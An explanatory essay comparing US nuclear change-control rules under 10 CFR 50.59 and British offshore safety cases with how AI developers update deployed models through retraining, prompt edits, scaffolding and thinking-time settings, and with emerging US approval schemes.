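# Nuclear and offshore change-control rules applied to continuously updated AI models

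## Permission to operate and AI models that keep changing

Change control is the part of safety regulation that deals with modifications. A company gets permission to run a dangerous installation, such as a nuclear reactor or an oil platform, by showing a regulator that the design is safe enough. It then alters the installation many times over the following decades. Change-control rules determine which alterations the company may make on its own authority and which need the regulator's consent before the work begins. The two most developed tests are the US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, and Britain's "material change" test for offshore installations. Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models alter them far more often than anyone alters a reactor, and mostly without asking a regulator first.

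Such rules exist because a regulator approves a plant as the operator has described it. Suppose an operator states that a reactor valve closes ten seconds after a pipe bursts, and the regulator approves the plant partly because that is fast enough to keep the fuel covered with water. A maintenance crew then fits a new motor, and the valve now takes twelve seconds. The approval was based on ten seconds, and nobody has shown that twelve is safe, although it probably is and the new motor may be better made than the old one.

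A regulator could require consent for every change to a plant. Reactor staff replace worn pumps with newer designs because the original maker has closed, reword procedures, move cables and repaint doors. If all of this needed consent, the regulator's engineers would spend most of their time on changes that don't affect safety, and operators would put off worthwhile improvements. The regulator could instead let the first permission cover all later changes. But then, after twenty years of modifications, each judged harmless by the people who made it, nobody outside the company would have assessed the plant that is actually running.

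In both industries, the operator sorts its own changes and takes only some of them to the regulator. Under the US nuclear rule, *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a licensee may make a change without the regulator's consent only if it leaves the operating limits in the licence untouched and meets none of eight criteria. Several criteria concern accidents, such as whether the change would increase the frequency of a known accident more than minimally or make a new type of accident possible. The licensee must record why it concluded that it needed no consent and send the regulator a summary of its changes at least every 24 months, so the regulator can check those decisions afterwards.

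### The documents behind a permission

A licence is a legal permission with conditions attached. The American nuclear regime dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own and run reactors if they held a federal licence, now issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To get one, a company submits a safety analysis report that describes the reactor and sets out the analyses showing that it is safe. The company must keep the report up to date, and under the Code of Federal Regulations any change made since the last update already counts as part of it. An engineer assessing a modification therefore compares it with the plant as described in the updated report, and that plant may differ a good deal from the one the regulator first licensed.

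British offshore operators work with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regime dates from 1992 and came out of the public inquiry into the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) trace the approach more broadly to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in industries such as energy and petrochemicals, where companies had shown that something was safe by following set design rules. Critics thought the rules gave companies little reason to examine their own systems as a whole. With a safety case, the burden of proof is on the operator, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

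Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. As an illustration, they sketch one for an imaginary AI model, without vouching for the numbers. The objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm, and the evidence includes capability tests. The scope matters most for change control because it contains the conditions under which the argument holds: how the developer trained the model, who has access to it, and what safeguards surround it. The sketch also leaves a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, as well as some further training. Once the developer has used up that margin, it has to write a new safety case.

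Some engineers argue that safety cases create false assurance, because a sound one is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

"Safety basis" is the general term for the documents, analyses and limits that the regulator relied on when it gave permission. For a reactor, it includes the safety analysis report and the operating limits in the licence, and for a platform it is the safety case that the regulator accepted. A change-control rule can't work without a safety basis, because applying the rule means checking whether a modification has moved the installation away from what somebody once showed to be safe.

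### What an AI service consists of

A chatbot is made up of several parts, and the company behind it can change each one separately, even though people speak of "the model" as if it were one object.

The core of an AI model is its weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model turns input into output. A developer can alter them by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. OpenAI did something similar in October 2025, when it trained its GPT-5 Instant model to recognise users in distress more reliably. A developer can also put different weights behind the same service. One common way to make a cheaper substitute is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs so that it learns much of what the larger one can do. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, paying ChatGPT users who exhaust their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking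 have received answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini since March 2026. OpenAI did not explain there whether it had used distillation to train the smaller model, but either way these users are switched to a different model.

Developers can also change a model's behavior without training by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before the user's text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the current and past prompts for its consumer apps. The programmer Willison (2026) found two for Claude Haiku 4.5, one from 15 October 2025 and a revised one from 18 January 2026, though the model's name stayed the same. Edits can be large. The Decoder reported that Anthropic cut 80 percent of the system prompt of its programming tool Claude Code because its newer models seemed to do better with fewer instructions.

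Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, retries or copies of itself to work with. It has been growing fast. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, in about a month in the autumn of 2026 the company introduced agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations, let its GPT-6 Pro model split a task among several agents in parallel, and connected ChatGPT to iCloud so that it can search a user's email and update their calendar. Scaffolding can let a model that could only write text act in somebody's accounts without any change to its weights.

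Changes to scaffolding also make performance gains harder to attribute. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it revised the scaffolding of its programming product, Codex, at the same time, and announced that tasks on a web-browsing benchmark finished 1.9 times faster than with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That figure combines the effects of the new model and the new scaffolding, so it does not show how much the scaffolding would have added on its own.

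The last is inference-time compute, the computing a model uses to respond rather than to train. Modern "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before replying, and they generally do better on hard problems when allowed more steps. The developer controls this allowance with a setting and can raise or lower it for millions of users in an afternoon.

A consent rule has to deal with five kinds of change: fine-tuning, distillation, edits to the system prompt, new tools and scaffolding, and more inference-time compute. Only the first two involve training.

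### One month in the life of a model

OpenAI's log gives a fair idea of the pace. Between 10 January and 10 February 2026 the OpenAI notes have entries for five separate dates on which the company altered GPT-5.2, its main general model at the time:

| Date | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Shortened the thinking time on the Standard and Light settings, and by mistake on the Extended setting too |
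| 22 January | Edited the system prompt of the Instant version to make it more conversational |
| 3 February | Shortened Standard thinking time again |
| 4 February | Restored Extended thinking time to its earlier level |
| 10 February | Updated the Instant version's response style |

If a regulator had reviewed these changes one at a time and spent thirty days on each, it would have finished the second on 11 March. By then, OpenAI's current models were GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. A real regulator could work faster, especially on small changes such as a friendlier prompt. Even so, requiring consent for every change looks much worse for AI models than for reactors, because a plant stays the same while engineers debate a change to it.

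The accidental change is harder to cover with a consent rule, because OpenAI could hardly have applied for consent to a change it did not intend. It took 25 days to restore the setting. The change gave the model less time to think, so if anything it made the model weaker, but an accidental change in the other direction would have given users a more capable system than the company intended to offer. A rule that relies on operators to apply for consent will miss such changes unless it also requires them to check that they are running the system they believe they are running.

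The log also contains an example that counts against the opposite policy. In June 2025 OpenAI deployed a new version of o4-mini meant to improve the length of the model's replies, then returned to the earlier version less than a week later because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Anyone judging the update by its purpose would have approved it, and a rule exempting "stylistic" changes would have allowed it too. But OpenAI caught the problem quickly and without a regulator, which is the best argument for leaving small updates to companies that monitor their own systems closely.

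Release notes describe how the product should now feel, so outsiders often cannot tell what kind of change was made. OpenAI said its 10 February update would make answers more measured and relevant, but did not say whether it had retrained the model or changed something around it. The NRC, by contrast, can get a written record of the reasoning behind a change if it wants one.

### Who approves the changes now

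In the United States, where the companies behind most of the strongest models are based, no published federal rule requires a developer to get approval before changing a model already in use. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A clause in the order bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

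In practice, the government has been stricter than the text of the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access to both. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 about two weeks later, after the government relaxed the controls, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then released it widely in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is now voluntary in name only. That seems about right for new flagship models. The MONITOR Act, a pending Senate bill, would legally require approval before release, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The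 strongest AI bills yet*.

All of these interventions concerned whether the public could have a new model, and none dealt with a longer thinking time, a rewritten prompt or a new connection to somebody's email. The scheme might cover such changes, but the White House has not published it, and in mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models it covers among the unknowns. People briefed on the scheme told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. One source summed up the definition to Axios (*Scoop*, 9 September 2026) as the government telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model.

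Perhaps they do. But OpenAI put GPT-6 Sol into its Codex product on 22 September 2026 and began replacing it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Under that definition, OpenAI alone decides whether GPT-6.1 Sol is a new model or an update. Nuclear and offshore regulators have spent decades trying to draw that line in words that an engineer can apply and an inspector can check. Where a similar rule for AI should draw it is still an open question.

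## What counts as a change under the US nuclear rule

An engineer who wants to change something at a US reactor answers a short series of questions under 10 CFR 50.59. Depending on the answers, the company must either take the matter straight to the NRC or can go ahead on its own.

| Question, in order | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does a more specific regulation govern this? | Follow that regulation | Next question |
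| Would it alter the operating limits in the licence? | Apply for consent | Next question |
| Screening: could it adversely affect a design function? | Next question | Go ahead |
| 50.59 evaluation: does it meet any of the eight criteria? | Apply for consent | Go ahead, record the reasons and report to the NRC |

How much enters this series depends on what counts as a "change", and the term includes several things most people wouldn't think of as changing a power station.

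### Hardware, paperwork, procedures and experiments

The Code of Federal Regulations defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the plant will perform it. A design function is a job, done by a piece of equipment or a procedure, that the safety analysis report relies on. The design function of the valve in the earlier example is to close off a broken pipe. Repainting the valve is not a change unless the paint gets into the mechanism.

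The "facility" that an operator may change consists of the structures, systems and components that the safety analysis report describes, together with their design and performance requirements and the analyses showing that they will work. An operator can therefore change the facility without altering any equipment. If engineers decide that the plant can tolerate a slower valve and relax its required closing time from ten seconds to twelve, they have made a change even though the valve still closes in ten.

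Procedures count when they contain information that the safety analysis report describes, such as how staff run a system, what they must do in an accident and how quickly. Suppose an accident analysis assumes that an operator in the control room starts a backup pump within ten minutes. A new checklist that puts two phone calls before that step could invalidate the assumption as much as a slower pump would, and the company has to evaluate the checklist with the same questions it would ask about the pump.

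The rule defines tests and experiments separately, probably because they may leave the plant unchanged. The definition covers any activity not described in the safety analysis report in which staff use equipment outside its design limits or in a way that conflicts with the report's analyses. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its turbine, while slowing down, could keep the cooling pumps running. A review limited to hardware modifications would not have covered that test.

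Ordinary maintenance does not count as a change. The NRC's March 2001 inspection guidance suggests telling the two apart by asking whether the plant will return to the same configuration when the work is over. Temporary alterations that support maintenance are also exempt, unless the operator expects one to stay in place for more than 90 days with the reactor at power. In that case, the operator has to review the alteration under 50.59. Temporary changes unrelated to maintenance do not get this exemption.

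All four definitions refer to the safety analysis report, so the rule covers only what the report covers. This was a weakness for years. Thompson (1997), in *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59*, conceded on behalf of the NRC's staff that the agency had not enforced the duty to update the reports well enough to get all new analyses into them. Some plants had modified equipment since licensing that their reports did not describe, and later changes to that equipment could escape the rule. Thompson also objected to operators deleting passages they considered unneeded. Such deletions could have reduced what the rule covered.

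### Specific regulations and the limits in the licence

Section 50.59 does not apply to a change when another regulation sets more specific criteria for it. Separate provisions govern quality assurance, security, emergency plans and the methods for calculating a loss of cooling water. Many plants also have a licence condition for fire protection, which lets the operator change its fire programme as long as the change does not impair its ability to shut the reactor down safely in a fire. One project can fall under several of these provisions, and the operator then handles each part under the one that applies to it.

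The technical specifications are the operating limits written into the licence, including how long the plant may run with a given piece of safety equipment out of service. An operator that wants to change one of them must get the NRC's consent through a licence amendment. It can skip the eight criteria, because it needs the amendment whatever they show. The 2001 guidance advises operators to check every change against the technical specifications, including changes to things that the safety analysis report doesn't mention.

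When a change needs the NRC's consent, the operator has to get it before putting the change into effect. In 1998 several companies worried that this would delay projects that take months or years to build. The NRC replied in its notice of the final rule that an operator may install and test a modification at its own risk while its application is pending, as long as the installation and testing do not themselves need consent. If the NRC then refuses, the operator has to revise the equipment or do without the benefit it hoped for.

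### Screening

Screening is the first step at which the operator has to judge a change's effects. The operator decides whether the change could adversely affect a design function, regardless of the size of the effect at this stage. Under the NRC's 2001 guidance, a change is adverse if it reduces the capability, performance, qualification or reliability of the equipment, or takes the plant outside the ranges in its existing analyses. Qualification here means proof that equipment will work in the conditions it may face, such as the heat and radiation of an accident. A change with no effects, or only good ones, screens out. If the engineer cannot rule out an adverse effect, the change screens in and goes to a 50.59 evaluation.

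It makes sense to ask whether a change is adverse before asking how large the effect is, because nearly every drawback looks small to the person proposing the change. If an engineer could screen out a change as "adverse, but trivially so", the company would settle its hardest cases at the stage with the least paperwork. In the 50.59 evaluation, the engineer must judge the size of the effect in writing, against stated criteria, and the company sends the NRC a summary.

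The valve now closes in twelve seconds instead of ten, which is a loss of performance, so the change screens in. Screening doesn't determine whether the extra two seconds matter. That is decided in the 50.59 evaluation, which may well conclude that they make no real difference and that the operator can go ahead without the regulator's consent.

Suppose instead that the manufacturer has discontinued the original motor and offers a successor with the same closing time, power draw and resistance to heat and radiation. The industry calls this an equivalent part. Operators mostly follow guidance from their trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (NEI 96-07, 2000), under which a finding that two parts are equivalent is enough to screen the replacement out. That finding can miss differences in characteristics the engineers didn't think to list.

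Fitting a valve with a motor that shuts it faster would need extra thought, because stopping a column of water abruptly can send a pressure surge along the pipe to equipment whose design function may include staying intact. The NRC's inspectors look for indirect effects like this one. Their guidance warns that engineers might miss them if they screen a change by searching the safety analysis report for the component's name. It also bars operators from leaving equipment out of the process merely because it isn't formally labeled "safety-related".

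For the controls that staff use, NEI 96-07 is stricter. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2020), changes to the "man-machine interface" screen in automatically under NEI 96-07. Rearranging the switches for the emergency pumps would therefore require a 50.59 evaluation even if every switch still did what it did before. That seems reasonable, because the definition of a change includes the way people control a design function, and a crew under pressure may reach for where a switch used to be. The Nuclear Energy Institute has since written separate screening guidance for digital controls.

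None of this guidance is law. The NRC endorsed the final version of NEI 96-07 in November 2000 as a generally acceptable way to comply, and operators may use another method if they can justify it. The NRC also warned operators not to assume that an example in the guidance fits their own plant.

### The 50.59 evaluation and the record

When a change screens in, engineers work out how it affects each system, which accidents it is relevant to, and what would happen if the new arrangement failed. They then check the change against the eight criteria one at a time, and if it meets any of them, the operator needs consent.

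Operators must assess each criterion separately, so a change that makes an accident less harmful but more frequent still fails on frequency. They must also assess each change separately, unless the changes depend on each other so closely that they cannot work apart. An operator therefore can't combine a modification that adds margin with one that uses it up and present the pair as neutral. During the consultation, a few commenters asked for a looser test that would let a company assess all the elements of one improvement project together, but the NRC's inspectors apply the narrower one.

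The company must keep records of changes to the facility until the licence ends, which may be decades later, and records of procedure changes, tests and experiments for five years. The 24-month report to the NRC need only include a brief description of each change and a summary of the 50.59 evaluation. So the NRC may not learn of a modification until almost two years after the plant began running with it.

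An alteration that has no adverse effect on a design function screens out, so the operator writes no 50.59 evaluation and has nothing to summarise in the report. The NRC will discover a wrong screening decision only if an inspector happens to pull the file or the equipment fails. This makes screening the weakest point in the scheme, though it is hard to see how to fix that without requiring operators to report even minor changes, such as a new pump seal.

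### The "unreviewed safety question" and Millstone

The rule dates from 1962, and for three decades after a 1968 revision it used a different test from today's. Operators needed consent if a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction already covered in the safety analysis report, if it might create the possibility of a different type of accident or malfunction, or if it reduced a "margin of safety" defined in the basis for a technical specification.

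The industry and the NRC's staff read these words differently. The old text covered any change by which the probability "may be increased", and the staff took this to mean that uncertainty about an increase was enough to require consent. Taken literally, that covers very many changes, because engineers can seldom prove that a probability has not increased. On consequences, the staff held that any rise in the calculated radiation dose above the figure in the safety analysis report required consent, whereas industry guidance from 1989 allowed some increases. Thompson's paper said that this guidance did not comply with the rule and that operators relying on it could face enforcement action. Many operators based their programmes on it at the time. The text also did not specify where to measure the margin of safety from or which documents to consult.

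In 1995 the NRC recognised that Unit 1 at Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut, had been refuelling in a way that its safety analysis report did not allow for. The plant had routinely moved its whole core of hot fuel into a storage pool, but the safety report's analysis of a normal refuelling assumed that only part of the core went there. The agency's chairman asked how the rules had let this happen. The staff spent 1996 reviewing the 50.59 process, and in September of that year sent the commissioners a report on the lessons of Millstone. The staff report traced much of the day-to-day difficulty with the rule to wording that staff and operators understood differently.

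The NRC proposed a revised rule in October 1998 and adopted the final version in October 1999. The new text replaced "may be increased" with "more than a minimal increase". It also replaced the margin of safety with two more specific criteria, one on the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material and one on changes to the methods of analysis. The revision added definitions of key terms, including "change", which the 1998 proposal defined as any modification, addition or removal. Most of the commenters on this point wanted a narrower definition, so that operators could screen out changes that would not affect design functions. Some noted that otherwise even trivial additions could need a 50.59 evaluation. The final definition covers only modifications, additions and removals that affect a design function, a way of controlling it or a supporting analysis, which makes screening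 possible. Most of the 60 comments came from utilities, and 40 of them endorsed the Nuclear Energy Institute's position, so the industry strongly influenced where screening begins. The new rule took effect in early 2001, after the NRC had endorsed the guidance for it.

The main failure at Millstone was that the plant's practice had drifted away from its safety analysis report, rather than a fault in the threshold for requiring an application. Even the most sensitive threshold is useless if nobody follows it. The way to prevent such drift is to keep the report accurate and compare it with what the plant does. The affair also exposed a disagreement over the rule's wording, which the rewrite addressed. So a case about a company straying outside its approved design could lead to a rule that requires fewer applications.

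The industry also complained about the old test. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, operators had been sending the NRC amendment requests for changes with little or no effect on the plant, and some had withdrawn beneficial changes after learning that they would need an amendment. The institute is a trade body with an interest in making this complaint, but the NRC's staff made a similar point in 1997, when it described the process as burdensome for changes that meet the definition but have little true safety significance.

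### A threshold for review

In the February 2000 draft of NEI 96-07, the Nuclear Energy Institute describes the rule as a "threshold for regulatory review—not the final determination of safety". NRC staff had described it in nearly the same way three years earlier. Under the guidance, an operator first concludes through ordinary engineering review that a change is safe and will work. It then uses 50.59 to determine whether it may proceed on that conclusion or must have the NRC check it first.

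A change can be safe and still need NRC approval. The valve change might be an example if the extra two seconds took a calculated result past one of the criteria, even though a careful analysis would show the fuel staying well covered. Passing 50.59 also doesn't show that a change is safe, because the evaluation measures how far the plant has moved from what the NRC reviewed. If the engineers got their original safety review wrong, the eight criteria may not expose the error.

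The NRC dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" in 1999, saying that it had blurred the line between deciding whether a change is safe and deciding whether it needs approval. The term sounds like an accusation, and a manager who hears it applied to his project might reasonably conclude that his engineers have found a danger. A neutral name should also make it a little easier for an engineer to tell colleagues that their project has to go to the regulator.

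### The operator decides and the NRC checks later

The operator answers all of these questions itself. Most plants' technical specifications require an on-site group of company employees to review proposed procedures and any modifications that affect safety, so the engineer who wants a change is rarely the only person to examine it.

The NRC checks companies' decisions afterwards, through inspection. In 2001 it had separate inspection procedures for 50.59 evaluations, permanent modifications and temporary modifications. Inspectors read the company's written reasons and judge whether they support its conclusion. When the NRC reviewed digital upgrades that operators had made under an industry guideline it endorsed in 2002, it found inconsistent engineering and faults in the written answers to the eight criteria. It issued a clarification in May 2018, sixteen years after endorsing the guideline.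 Thompson, however, reported that the staff had concerns about only a small subset of the situations that operators evaluate, and that inspections had shown the quality of the work improving since the industry guidance of 1989. He gave no error rate, and the judgement that the system mostly works rests largely on the NRC's own impression.

Self-assessment has a gap when a plant departs from its design without anyone deciding to change it, as when a pump wears down or an inspector discovers that a pipe never matched its drawing. OpenAI's accidental cut to its model's thinking time was a deviation of this sort. The NRC gives the operator a limited time to correct the problem. If the operator promptly restores the original condition, it needs no 50.59 evaluation. If it passes up the first suitable opportunity, such as a shutdown long enough for the repair, the delay counts as a decision to change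 the plant under the 1997 staff position, and the operator has to start on the 50.59 questions. If the condition turns out to need NRC consent, a running reactor can normally keep running, provided that the necessary equipment still works and the operator applies within days. Once the reactor has shut down, the staff would not let it restart until the operator had fixed the condition or obtained consent.

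The NRC is now proposing to let operators decide more for themselves. In July 2026 it published *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule that includes two amendments to 50.59. One would let operators use numerical estimates of risk to show that a change makes an accident or malfunction no more than minimally more likely. The other would let them change certain methods of analysis without NRC consent if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their computer models. Comments closed on 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the NRC had finalised its first major reactor rule under President Trump's 2025 order to overhaul the agency's regulations. That was a different rule, so the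 present text of 50.59 still stood at that point.

In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the proposal but found that the draft guidance gives operators few criteria for judging whether a plant keeps adequate safety margins and enough independent layers of protection. Operators using the risk numbers would also have to show both. NRC staff now check such judgements when they review applications for consent, but under the proposal operators often would not have to apply. The committee therefore recommended that early audits or inspections of these "licensee self-approvals" concentrate on the judgements, and that the NRC adjust its guidance in light of the results. That advice depends on having inspectors available, and Nuclear News reported that in March 2026 the NRC approved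 an overhaul of its routine inspections to make them leaner and more focused on risk.

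## When a nuclear change needs prior approval

Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator that wants to make a significant change to a US reactor must get its licence amended first. The NRC has wide discretion to decide which changes are significant, and it has set eight criteria for this in 50.59(c)(2). An operator whose change meets any of them can drop the change, redesign it until it meets none, or apply for an amendment.

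| The change would... | The operator needs consent if... |
|---|---|
| make a known accident more frequent | the increase is more than minimal: by calculation, over 10 percent, unless the accident stays rarer than once in a million years |
| make a malfunction of important equipment more likely | the increase is more than minimal: by calculation, more than double |
| raise the radiation dose from a known accident | the increase is over a tenth of the remaining margin to the legal limit, or the dose passes the NRC's guideline value |
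| raise the radiation dose from a known malfunction | the same |
| make a new type of accident possible | the accident is about as likely as those already analysed |
| make possible a malfunction with a new result | the malfunction is about as likely as those already analysed |
| affect a design limit on a barrier that holds in radioactive material | the plant would exceed the limit, or the limit itself would change |
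| replace or alter a method of analysis | the results give the operator more room, unless the NRC has approved the method for that use |

The Code of Federal Regulations does not define "minimal". The numbers come from the Nuclear Energy Institute's February 2000 draft of NEI 96-07.

### Likelier accidents and malfunctions

Engineers usually answer the questions about likelihood by judgement. If the altered equipment still meets the NRC's requirements and the applicable design codes, they may treat any increase in likelihood as minimal. Otherwise, the operator needs the NRC's prior approval.

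An operator that calculates an accident's frequency may raise it by up to 10 percent without prior approval. An accident expected once in 10,000 years could become one expected about once in 9,100. The allowance is much larger for very rare accidents, because the operator only has to keep them rarer than once in a million years. One expected once in ten million years could become nearly ten times as frequent. Because the 10 percent limit applies only to operators that choose to calculate, engineers have a mild reason not to calculate.

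The allowance also applies anew to each change, because each is compared with the report as updated for earlier changes. After eight changes that each used the full 10 percent, the accident would be more than twice as frequent as before the first, and the operator would not have needed consent for any of them. Few plants can have come close to this, because most modifications do not affect how often accidents start.

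A change may as much as double the calculated chance of an equipment malfunction without needing prior approval. Both figures match those in a December 1998 paper by the NRC's staff. The Nuclear Energy Institute warns that the doubling limit suits single components better than whole systems. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years on average, and its emergency generators all fail to start once in 1,000 attempts. The plant then loses all its alternating current once in 20,000 years. If a change doubles the failure rate of the generators as a group, the plant loses all its alternating current once in 10,000 years. The change meets the malfunction limit but far exceeds the limit on accident frequency, because the blackout has become 100 percent more frequent.

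Some changes need prior approval regardless of the numerical results. These include raising the stress on a part above the limit in its design code and reducing redundancy or independence between systems. For example, connecting two separate cooling systems with a pipe may let one fault disable both. But the guidance allows an operator to replace an automatic action with a manual one without prior approval if the operator has trained its staff, shown that they can finish in the time available, and considered how they would recover from a mistake.

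An effect on likelihood can also count as more than minimal only if it is discernible and attributable to the change. When the uncertainty is so large that nobody could reasonably conclude that the likelihood has increased, the operator may treat the effect as negligible. The NRC's staff had interpreted the old rule in the opposite way. The reversal probably does little harm at reactors, where engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves. In a field with poor data, it would let companies make most changes without prior approval, so those that understood their systems least would file the fewest applications.

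### Worse consequences

In 50.59, "consequences" means radiation dose to the public or to control room staff. A change that would wreck a turbine in an accident but release no radioactive material has no consequences in this sense. The relevant dose is the one the operator calculated, not any independent estimate by the NRC.

Three numbers settle the matter. Let D be the dose in the operator's current analysis of an accident, L the legal limit, and G the guideline value that NRC reviewers use for that type of accident, which can be much lower than the limit. The change may add at most a tenth of the remaining margin, (L − D) ÷ 10, and the new dose must not exceed G. If D is already above G, the operator may add only 0.1 rem. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose. Americans receive about 0.6 rem a year over the whole body, from all sources.)

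Suppose a pipe break would give a person at the edge of the site a dose of 25 rem to the thyroid, the gland where radioactive iodine collects. The slow valve's extra two seconds let out more steam and raise the dose to 29 rem. The legal limit is 300 rem, so the remaining margin is 275 rem, and a tenth of that is 27.5 rem. If the guideline value for this accident is 30 rem, the valve passes because the increase of 4 rem is below 27.5 and the final dose is below 30. If the dose had risen to 31 rem, the operator would have needed consent, even though the increase was only 6 rem.

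The figures for the valve come from one of five worked examples in NEI 96-07, where they belong to a ruptured steam generator tube. The full set looks like this:

| Accident in the example | Dose before (rem) | Dose after (rem) | Largest increase allowed (rem) | Consent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped or damaged fuel, thyroid dose off site | 50 | 70 | 25 | No |
| Ruptured steam generator tube, thyroid dose off site | 25 | 29 | 5 | No |
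| Dropped or damaged fuel, thyroid dose off site | 25 | 65 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Loss of cooling water, whole-body dose in the control room | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Dropped or damaged fuel, thyroid dose off site | 77 | 77.1 | 0.1 | No |

A rise from 25 to 65 rem needs consent here, while a rise from 50 to 70 rem does not, even though it ends at a higher dose. This makes sense if the test is meant to measure how far the plant has moved from the analysis on record rather than how dangerous it is, since the first plant has moved by 40 rem and the second by only 20.

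The control-room limit is the strictest, at 5 rem. A plant at 4 rem has a margin of 1 rem and may use a tenth of it without prior approval. It seems right that operators who have used most of their margin get very little freedom. But the plant that went from 25 to 65 rem in one step could have got there without prior approval through two unrelated changes of 20 rem each, because the allowance is recalculated after each change and would still have been 25.5 rem for the second. The rule against splitting up a single project stops operators from doing this deliberately, but it doesn't stop two independent projects, years apart, from having the same effect.

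### New kinds of accident or malfunction

A change also needs consent if it makes possible a type of accident that the safety analysis report doesn't cover, but only if that accident is about as likely as the ones already in the report. An accident that would take several independent failures at once doesn't count, nor does a new cause or a milder version of an accident the report already covers. For example, if the report covers a break in a large pipe, adding a small high-pressure pipe in the same area doesn't create a new type of accident.

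A nuclear operator needs prior approval for a change that makes a very unlikely accident a realistic possibility. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives the example of several steam generator tubes rupturing together. Engineers have studied that accident extensively, but many plants leave it out of their safety basis because it is so improbable.

For malfunctions, the operator considers the result and ignores the cause. A new pump may fail in ways the old one could not, but if each failure simply stops the pump, and the report already covers a stopped pump, the result is not new. By contrast, if an operator fits a permanently open vent line to the outlet of an emergency cooling pump, gas could collect in the system and keep it from working properly, which might be a result that nobody has analysed.

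These two criteria depend on how well engineers list what could go wrong, because engineers can't check whether the report covers the gas in the pipe unless they have thought of it.

### Barrier limits

Three barriers stand between a reactor's radioactive material and the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building. The safety analysis report gives numerical limits for each barrier, such as the highest pressure the containment is designed to take, that engineers use to judge whether the barrier will hold. An operator needs prior approval for a change that would take the plant past one of these limits or alter the limit itself.

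An operator needs prior approval to change any of the basic numbers on which the NRC licensed its plant, however small the change and whether it tightens or loosens a limit. In one of the Nuclear Energy Institute's examples, engineers find corrosion inside a containment designed for 55 pounds per square inch and conclude that it can now support only 48. The operator proposes to lower the limit to 48, and needs approval even though the new limit is tighter.

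Operators have more freedom to change less important quantities, such as the flow from a backup water pump. If an operator reduces that flow, less heat leaves the reactor, the cooling water gets hotter, and its pressure rises. The operator traces these effects and needs prior approval if the pressure would pass its limit.

The operator may use all the margin below a barrier's limit as long as the limit itself doesn't change. A change that raised the calculated peak pressure in a containment from 45 to 49 pounds per square inch, against a limit of 50, would pass. The criterion for dose is much stricter and lets an operator use only a tenth of the margin at a time. But the limit on a barrier already includes some caution. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes it as the point where confidence in the barrier starts to fall, and the barrier would normally fail well beyond that.

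### Why a new method of analysis can need approval

An operator that may use all the calculated room below a limit could create more room by changing the calculation, without changing the plant. It therefore needs the NRC's consent to alter part of a method in the safety analysis report, unless the new results are conservative or essentially the same. It also needs consent to switch to another method, unless the NRC has approved that method for the intended use.

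A revised calculation method is "conservative" if it gives a result closer to the safety limit. Suppose the containment pressure limit is 50 psi and the current method calculates a peak of 45. The operator may adopt a method that gives 48 without prior approval, but must apply for approval to use one that gives 40, because the lower result adds 5 psi of calculated margin that the operator could then use up.

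Suppose the operator could freely adopt the more favourable method, and then wanted to make a modification that adds 8 pounds to the peak. Under the old method, the peak would rise from 45 to 53, above the limit, and the operator would need consent. Under the new method, it would rise from 40 to 48, below the limit, so the operator could make the same modification without consent.

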